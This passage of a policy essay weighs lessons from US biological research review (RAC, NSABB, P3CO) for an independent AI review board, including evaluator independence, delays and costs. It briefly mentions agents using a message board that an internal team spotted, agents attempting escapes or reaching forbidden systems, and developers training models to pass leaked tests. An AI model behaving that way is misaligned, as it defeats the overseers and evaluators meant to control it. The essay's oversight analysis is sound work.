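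Both companies choose their own evaluators, and because the programmes are voluntary, no law requires them to keep one they no longer want. Even METR's agreement covers only six people. Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside large banks, but Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that big banks have whole teams of examiners, who follow procedures established over decades (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents.

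### Ways to widen the pool

A government board could hire people with company experience and require them to recuse themselves from cases where they have an interest. Recusal rules are easy to adopt, but with so few frontier companies, a board might often lose the members who understand a case best. The July 2026 policy on biological research requires members of both the local committees and the ITPRB to be free of conflicts of interest, but these rules are too new to show how well they work. In 2012, Osterholm complained about the experts who advised the NSABB, so recusal rules should cover expert witnesses as well as members.

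A cooling-off period makes people wait before they move between a company and its reviewer. The Risky Research Review Act would make federal employees wait three years before joining its board. The same wait for AI company staff would exclude people with recent experience, since someone who left three years ago last worked on models of GPT-4's generation. A better rule would let people join the board soon after leaving a company, keep them off that company's cases for a while, and make them wait before taking a job at any company they had reviewed.

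OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols. Organisations may need them as much as individuals do. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned OpenAI down. An evaluator that hopes for such an offer has a reason to stay on good terms with the company it evaluates.

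An AI board would need a technical staff, because reading training records is a full-time job, as the Hugging Face investigators found. The NSABB's small budget can cover meetings but not a staff of this kind. Higher public pay would help a board keep full-time experts.

Companies could also lend staff to a board for a year or so. These staff would bring current knowledge but would expect to return to their company. The NSABB has non-voting members from government departments, which is a partial precedent. An AI board could likewise let company staff share what they know without voting, and exclude them from cases involving their employer.

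A similar option is to have rival companies test each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic have done this with their public models, and VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's view that no single team can explore every useful kind of test. Rival staff have the right skills and no loyalty to the developer, but they might exaggerate its faults, or go easy on it in the hope of the same treatment. A company would also hesitate to show them an unreleased model.

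Governments can hire private testers instead. In 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, authorised Scale AI to evaluate models on its behalf (FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*). Scale AI mainly sold AI training data, so it had commercial ties like Accenture's.

Secure remote access could bring in many more academics without making them move. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) examine safeguards for remote tests that go deeper than asking a model questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them could train its model to pass. A secure system has to protect both sides. The failed plan to share the H5N1 details securely is a discouraging precedent.

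One panel could establish the technical facts and another body could make the decision. People with company ties could then contribute to the evidence without voting on the outcome. Gene therapy oversight worked roughly this way after 1996, when the RAC discussed trials in public and the FDA approved or refused them. P3CO also separated the advisers from the decision-maker, but the decision-maker was the agency that wanted to fund the research.

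When the NSABB split over Fouchier's paper, its members disagreed about both the danger and the benefits, which shows how hard it can be to separate facts from judgments. A separate fact-finding panel could at least have reported which experiments would settle the factual question about the viruses.

### Whether insiders inform the reviewer or capture it

Some people think no review can work without company insiders. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but not replace it, because internal teams know their systems so well. Events at OpenAI partly support this, since an internal team saw agents using the message board in May, weeks before any outsider knew of it. According to thezvi, three OpenAI safety researchers were also closely involved in METR's investigation.

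OpenAI later fired those researchers. A spokesperson said they had broken the company's rules on sensitive information, but two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators (Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), reposting CNBC). OpenAI disputed this. Either way, other employees may now be more cautious about talking to outsiders. A law protecting such conversations would help reviewers use insiders' knowledge without hiring them.

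Other people worry that reviewers who come from the companies will share their former employers' assumptions or hope to work for them again. METR's criticism of Anthropic doesn't resolve this concern, because one independent-minded evaluator can't show how others would behave.

A public body could test both views. It could plant known faults in several models, as researchers do with model organisms, and give identical records to current company staff, former staff and specialists who had never worked for a developer. If the specialists missed faults that the others found, the board would need insiders. To test for capture, it could ask reviewers to rate ambiguous evidence and tell only some of them which company it came from. If people with ties to that company were more lenient when they knew its name, the board should exclude them from its decisions.

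Apollo's reports on OpenAI may provide some evidence sooner. Nightingale's researchers expect Apollo to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. If the reason is missing records, recruiting more experts won't help until companies are required to provide better access. If Apollo gets the records but can't interpret them, the case for bringing in people who have trained such models will be much stronger.

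## What the biological record shows about risk, delay and cost

Independent expert review is justified only if it makes research safer without excessive delay or expense. Supporters of a national body for AI tend to assume that the biological ones did some good, while opponents tend to assume that they mostly caused delay. The United States has half a century of experience with such bodies, but its agencies kept few of the records that would help settle the question. They counted some of the projects they reviewed, published little about how long reviews took, and had no way to count the accidents that review may have prevented.

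### How many projects, and how long they waited

The best figures for P3CO come from GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), the audit that criticised the process for its secrecy. HHS had reviewed only three proposals by September 2022, all on influenza. Two were bird flu projects that began in 2013 and stopped during the 2014 pause. HHS reviewed them in 2018 and let them continue. The third team switched to methods that did not involve enhanced pathogens, and NIH then funded the work. Epstein adds a fourth proposal, from 2024, which mainly involved enhanced pathogens and did not win approval.

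| | Projects examined | Changed | Refused or stopped | Time taken | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAC (gene transfer trials) | Over 1,000 trials registered by 2013; public review of 100% of new ones in 1992, 37% in 2002 and 20% in 2012 | No figure given | No figure for the early years; no power to refuse after 1996 | 15 days to learn whether a public review was needed; public meetings every three months | Institute of Medicine |
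| 2014 pause | 21 projects with affected experiments | No figure given | The affected experiments, unless an agency exempted them as urgent | About 38 months before HHS could fund such work again | GAO |
| P3CO | 4 from 2018 to 2024 | 3 | 1 | No figure given | GAO; Epstein |
| 2025 suspension | No figure given | No figure given | Flagged projects, still paused on 28 July 2026 | Nearly 15 months by that date | NIH |

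The Congressional Research Service describes the 2014 pause differently, as 18 letters to 14 institutions. The two counts may be compatible, since one letter could cover several projects.

The P3CO committee reviewed only four proposals, but all four were changed or refused, which contradicts Reason's complaint that the committee let almost everything through unchanged. It is unclear how much safer the changes made the research.

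The suspensions of 2014 and 2025 caused the longest waits. The two bird flu teams waited more than three years for their review to begin. A gene therapy team whose trial the RAC selected for public discussion might have waited a few months for the next meeting, and most teams in 2012 had their answer in about two weeks.

### What the RAC didn't know about Jesse Gelsinger's trial

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 when he died in September 1999, four days after researchers at the University of Pennsylvania gave him a modified virus. The virus carried a working copy of a gene that he needed to process ammonia. His condition was mild enough to control with diet and drugs, and he had volunteered to help test the treatment's safety.

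The RAC had reviewed the trial plan in 1995, when it still examined every protocol. According to press accounts at the time, the committee asked the researchers to inject the virus into an ordinary vein instead of delivering it directly to the liver. The FDA later approved the liver route, and nobody told the RAC.

The Institute of Medicine lists other failures that investigators later found in how the trial reported serious side effects, how the FDA shared information with NIH and the RAC, and how the researchers handled conflicts of interest. Many gene therapy researchers elsewhere had been sending their required reports of side effects to the FDA but not to NIH, so the RAC couldn't look for patterns across trials.

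NIH and the FDA agreed to coordinate these reports. In 2004 they opened a shared database where researchers could file them electronically and the public could read summaries. The RAC's quarterly safety reviews also came to cover hundreds of amendments and annual reports on ongoing trials.

The volunteer's death in this trial is better evidence against reviewing a project only once than against prior review itself. Opponents of prior review can fairly point out that a national committee had examined the trial. But the committee had asked for a different procedure from the one the researchers eventually used, and it lacked information that might have led it to object again. An AI board would also lack important information if a developer later gave the model new tools, or had a near miss, without telling the board.

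### Who referred projects under P3CO

All three proposals in GAO's audit came from NIAID, one of NIH's 27 institutes and centres. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told GAO that it rarely funded this kind of research and had received no requests for it. The FDA said it had funded none. This explains why neither agency referred any proposals. The main uncertainty is how many NIAID should have referred.

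GAO compared P3CO with five elements of effective oversight that it had previously applied to nuclear safety and high-containment laboratories. It found shortcomings in two of them, transparency and the ability to perform reviews. The ability to perform reviews fell short because agencies had to refer research that they "reasonably anticipated" would involve an enhanced pathogen, and nobody had defined that phrase. One expert told the auditors that it could mean either more likely than not or certain.

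Officials at HHS and the CDC accepted that the wording of the criteria was open to interpretation and said more clarity would help. NIH officials called the criteria well defined. Yet NIAID had written its own guidance on applying them, instructing staff to lean towards including a project if they were unsure.

That guidance is some evidence that NIAID was not trying to keep projects from HHS, although it doesn't show what staff did in practice. GAO concluded that HHS had no assurance it was seeing every relevant proposal, which does not establish that NIAID withheld any. GAO recommended a written standard for "reasonably anticipated", and HHS neither agreed nor disagreed.

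### Why there were so few cases

Epstein reports that the people who helped write the P3CO policy were surprised to see only four reviews in seven years. He contrasts that number with a survey that asked biosafety professionals whether their institutions did research that might generate enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. Of the 361 who answered, 63 said yes. Some of those 63 may have been colleagues, but Epstein thinks they came from dozens of institutions. Either many respondents misunderstood the definition or the policy missed most of the research it was meant to cover.

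There are at least three possible reasons for the low count, and each would have left different evidence.

If the policy deterred researchers, they would have dropped or redesigned dangerous projects before applying. Applications for such work would then have fallen after 2017, and by more in the United States than in countries without a similar review. Researchers could also say in a confidential survey what they had decided not to propose. HHS could help by releasing the number of proposals that researchers withdrew after agencies referred them. The Congressional Research Service says HHS has not done so.

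If the definition was too narrow, independent experts reading the unreferred proposals would agree that the proposals fell outside it but still consider some of them dangerous. If agencies under-reported, the experts would find some that met the definition and should have gone to HHS. They could read a random sample instead of every proposal. If one in 20 of NIAID's unreferred proposals on dangerous viruses had met the definition, a sample of 60 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one. The ITPRB's optional audits could provide this evidence for the new system.

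Officials found 21 projects with experiments affected by the 2014 pause, but only two of them appear among the four that HHS later reviewed. P3CO's narrower definition, which covered only likely pandemic threats to people, could account for much of the drop. Researchers may also have finished, abandoned or redesigned some of the other 19 projects, and officials may have failed to refer some that qualified. Someone with access to the files could find out which of these explanations are right.

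An AI board should record from its first day how many projects developers considered submitting, how many they changed before submitting, and how many they decided were exempt.

### Whether the absence of disasters counts as success

Recombinant DNA research did not cause the epidemics that some scientists feared in the 1970s. Gostin, Altevogt and Pope (2014) write in *Future Oversight of Recombinant DNA Research* that the concerns behind the RAC had largely abated over four decades. These concerns included harm to people outside the research and the creation of germs that could spread.

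Whether the RAC deserves credit for this outcome depends on how dangerous the research was to begin with. If the danger was tiny, careful and careless laboratories would both have had clean records. There is some evidence that it was tiny. When NIH exempted most experiments with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* in 1981, the feared epidemics still didn't come, so the strict rules on those experiments probably hadn't prevented them.

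A clean record is also weak evidence that the risk of a rare disaster is low. If each of 1,000 projects had a one in 1,000 chance of starting an epidemic, there would still be about a 37 percent chance that none of them would start one. With only four projects, as under P3CO, even a very high risk per project could easily go unnoticed.

The early rules were still defensible as a temporary precaution, because nobody knew in 1976 that the danger would turn out to be small. That uncertainty justified caution, but it does not show that review prevented any harm.

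Researchers could learn more by counting less dramatic events, such as infections among laboratory staff, equipment failures and contained escapes, and comparing projects that had national review with similar ones that did not. This would be difficult in biology because accident reports are scattered. Even with good data, the effect of national review would be hard to separate from that of other oversight. The two bird flu projects that HHS reviewed in 2018, for example, also came under the select-agent rules and the policy on dual-use research.

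AI developers can record attempted escapes automatically, so a board could make this comparison more easily. For instance, it could check whether agents reached forbidden systems less often in reviewed test environments than in unreviewed ones.

### The costs scientists report

Gostin and colleagues write that the RAC's reviews of individual trials rarely added value to the existing system and caused significant delays and paperwork, but they give no figures for the delays. Their criticism also applies less to AI, which has no other regulator to rely on.

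The Institute of Medicine found some support for lighter review in Britain, which had moved most of its gene therapy committee's duties to other review groups. People involved in drug development reported that the system became more efficient and no less safe for patients. They had an interest in faster approvals, so their reports are weaker evidence than a comparison of injuries before and after the change would be.

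Other drawbacks are predictions. In 2023 the NSABB recommended ending the automatic exemptions for disease surveillance and vaccine development. In *Oversight of Pathogen Research Must Be Carefully Calibrated and Clearly Defined*, Lowen, Casadevall and colleagues (2023) replied that even a fast review would slow this work when an outbreak made it most urgent. They doubted that scientists could have tracked the COVID-19 virus and developed vaccines so quickly under such rules. Epstein answers that these goals are worthy but do not justify unlimited risk, so researchers who want to make a pandemic pathogen for these purposes should have to show that the benefits are worth the risk. The 2024 policy would have ended the exemptions, but it was halted too soon for anyone to find out whether it would slow this work.

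The 2025 suspension stopped research already under way. Scientists complained that it had halted projects on tuberculosis and antibodies, and press reports that year put the total in the dozens. NIH gave no count in its July 2026 notice. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, so delaying a useful study of it can also cause deaths, although nobody can say which of the halted projects would have led to a better treatment.

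Not everyone who wanted stricter rules has welcomed the July 2026 policy. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford University epidemiologist, has long argued for tighter control of risky pathogen research. In an extract republished as SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), he says the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", depending on how officials carry it out. Another critic in the same extract thinks the policy is meant to discourage infectious disease research in general.

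The case for accepting some delay dates to 2014, when the Cambridge Working Group, a group of scientists, called for limits on creating potential pandemic pathogens until there was a quantitative assessment of the risks and benefits. If one accident could kill millions, losing a few years of research may be justified. That reasoning applies only to experiments that could start a pandemic, so it can't justify stopping a tuberculosis study that poses no such risk. The harm to research in 2025 therefore depended largely on how broadly officials interpreted the definition and how long they took to replace the suspension with a working review.

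According to *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, a 2020 commentary, the White House guidance behind P3CO called for an assessment of the policy's impact on research programmes and institutions. It is unclear whether anyone completed the assessment.

### Ninety days against seven weeks

The ITPRB is supposed to finish an ordinary review within 90 days. Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into an index of model capability. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the median time a model spent at the top of that index was about seven weeks. A model that was the world's best at the start of a 90-day review would probably be behind at least one rival by the end.

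This is a serious objection to a board that reviews finished models just before release. The company couldn't sell its product during the review, and foreign rivals might not have to wait.

The seven-week figure overstates the difficulty for a board that reviews training plans. It measures how often any company takes the lead, and each company starts major training runs less often than that. A board with enough staff could also review several companies' plans at the same time. Most importantly, a developer must reserve computing power and prepare data well before a run begins. If it submitted its plan on 1 December for a run starting on 1 March, a 90-day review would cause no delay unless the board asked for changes.

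Many dangerous experiments depend even less on release dates. A university team that wants to train a small model to lie can usually wait a few months without losing much, and its results may be just as useful after a new model has become the most capable.

Speed matters more once a training run has started. A developer may want to change its training method halfway through, and it can't leave thousands of expensive chips idle for three months while a board considers the change. Speed also matters for safety tests on a newly trained model. If staff are already using the model, a long wait for permission to test it would leave them working with a system whose dangers nobody had measured.

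Biology has a precedent for faster review. The FDA has 30 days to decide whether a proposed trial of a new gene therapy may go ahead or must wait for more data, and by 2013 it was receiving 40 to 60 of these applications a year. It can work at that pace partly because it has permanent staff and encourages researchers to discuss their plans before they apply. An AI board could adopt both practices, and if it had already approved a company's test facility, urgent safety tests could start on the day training ended.
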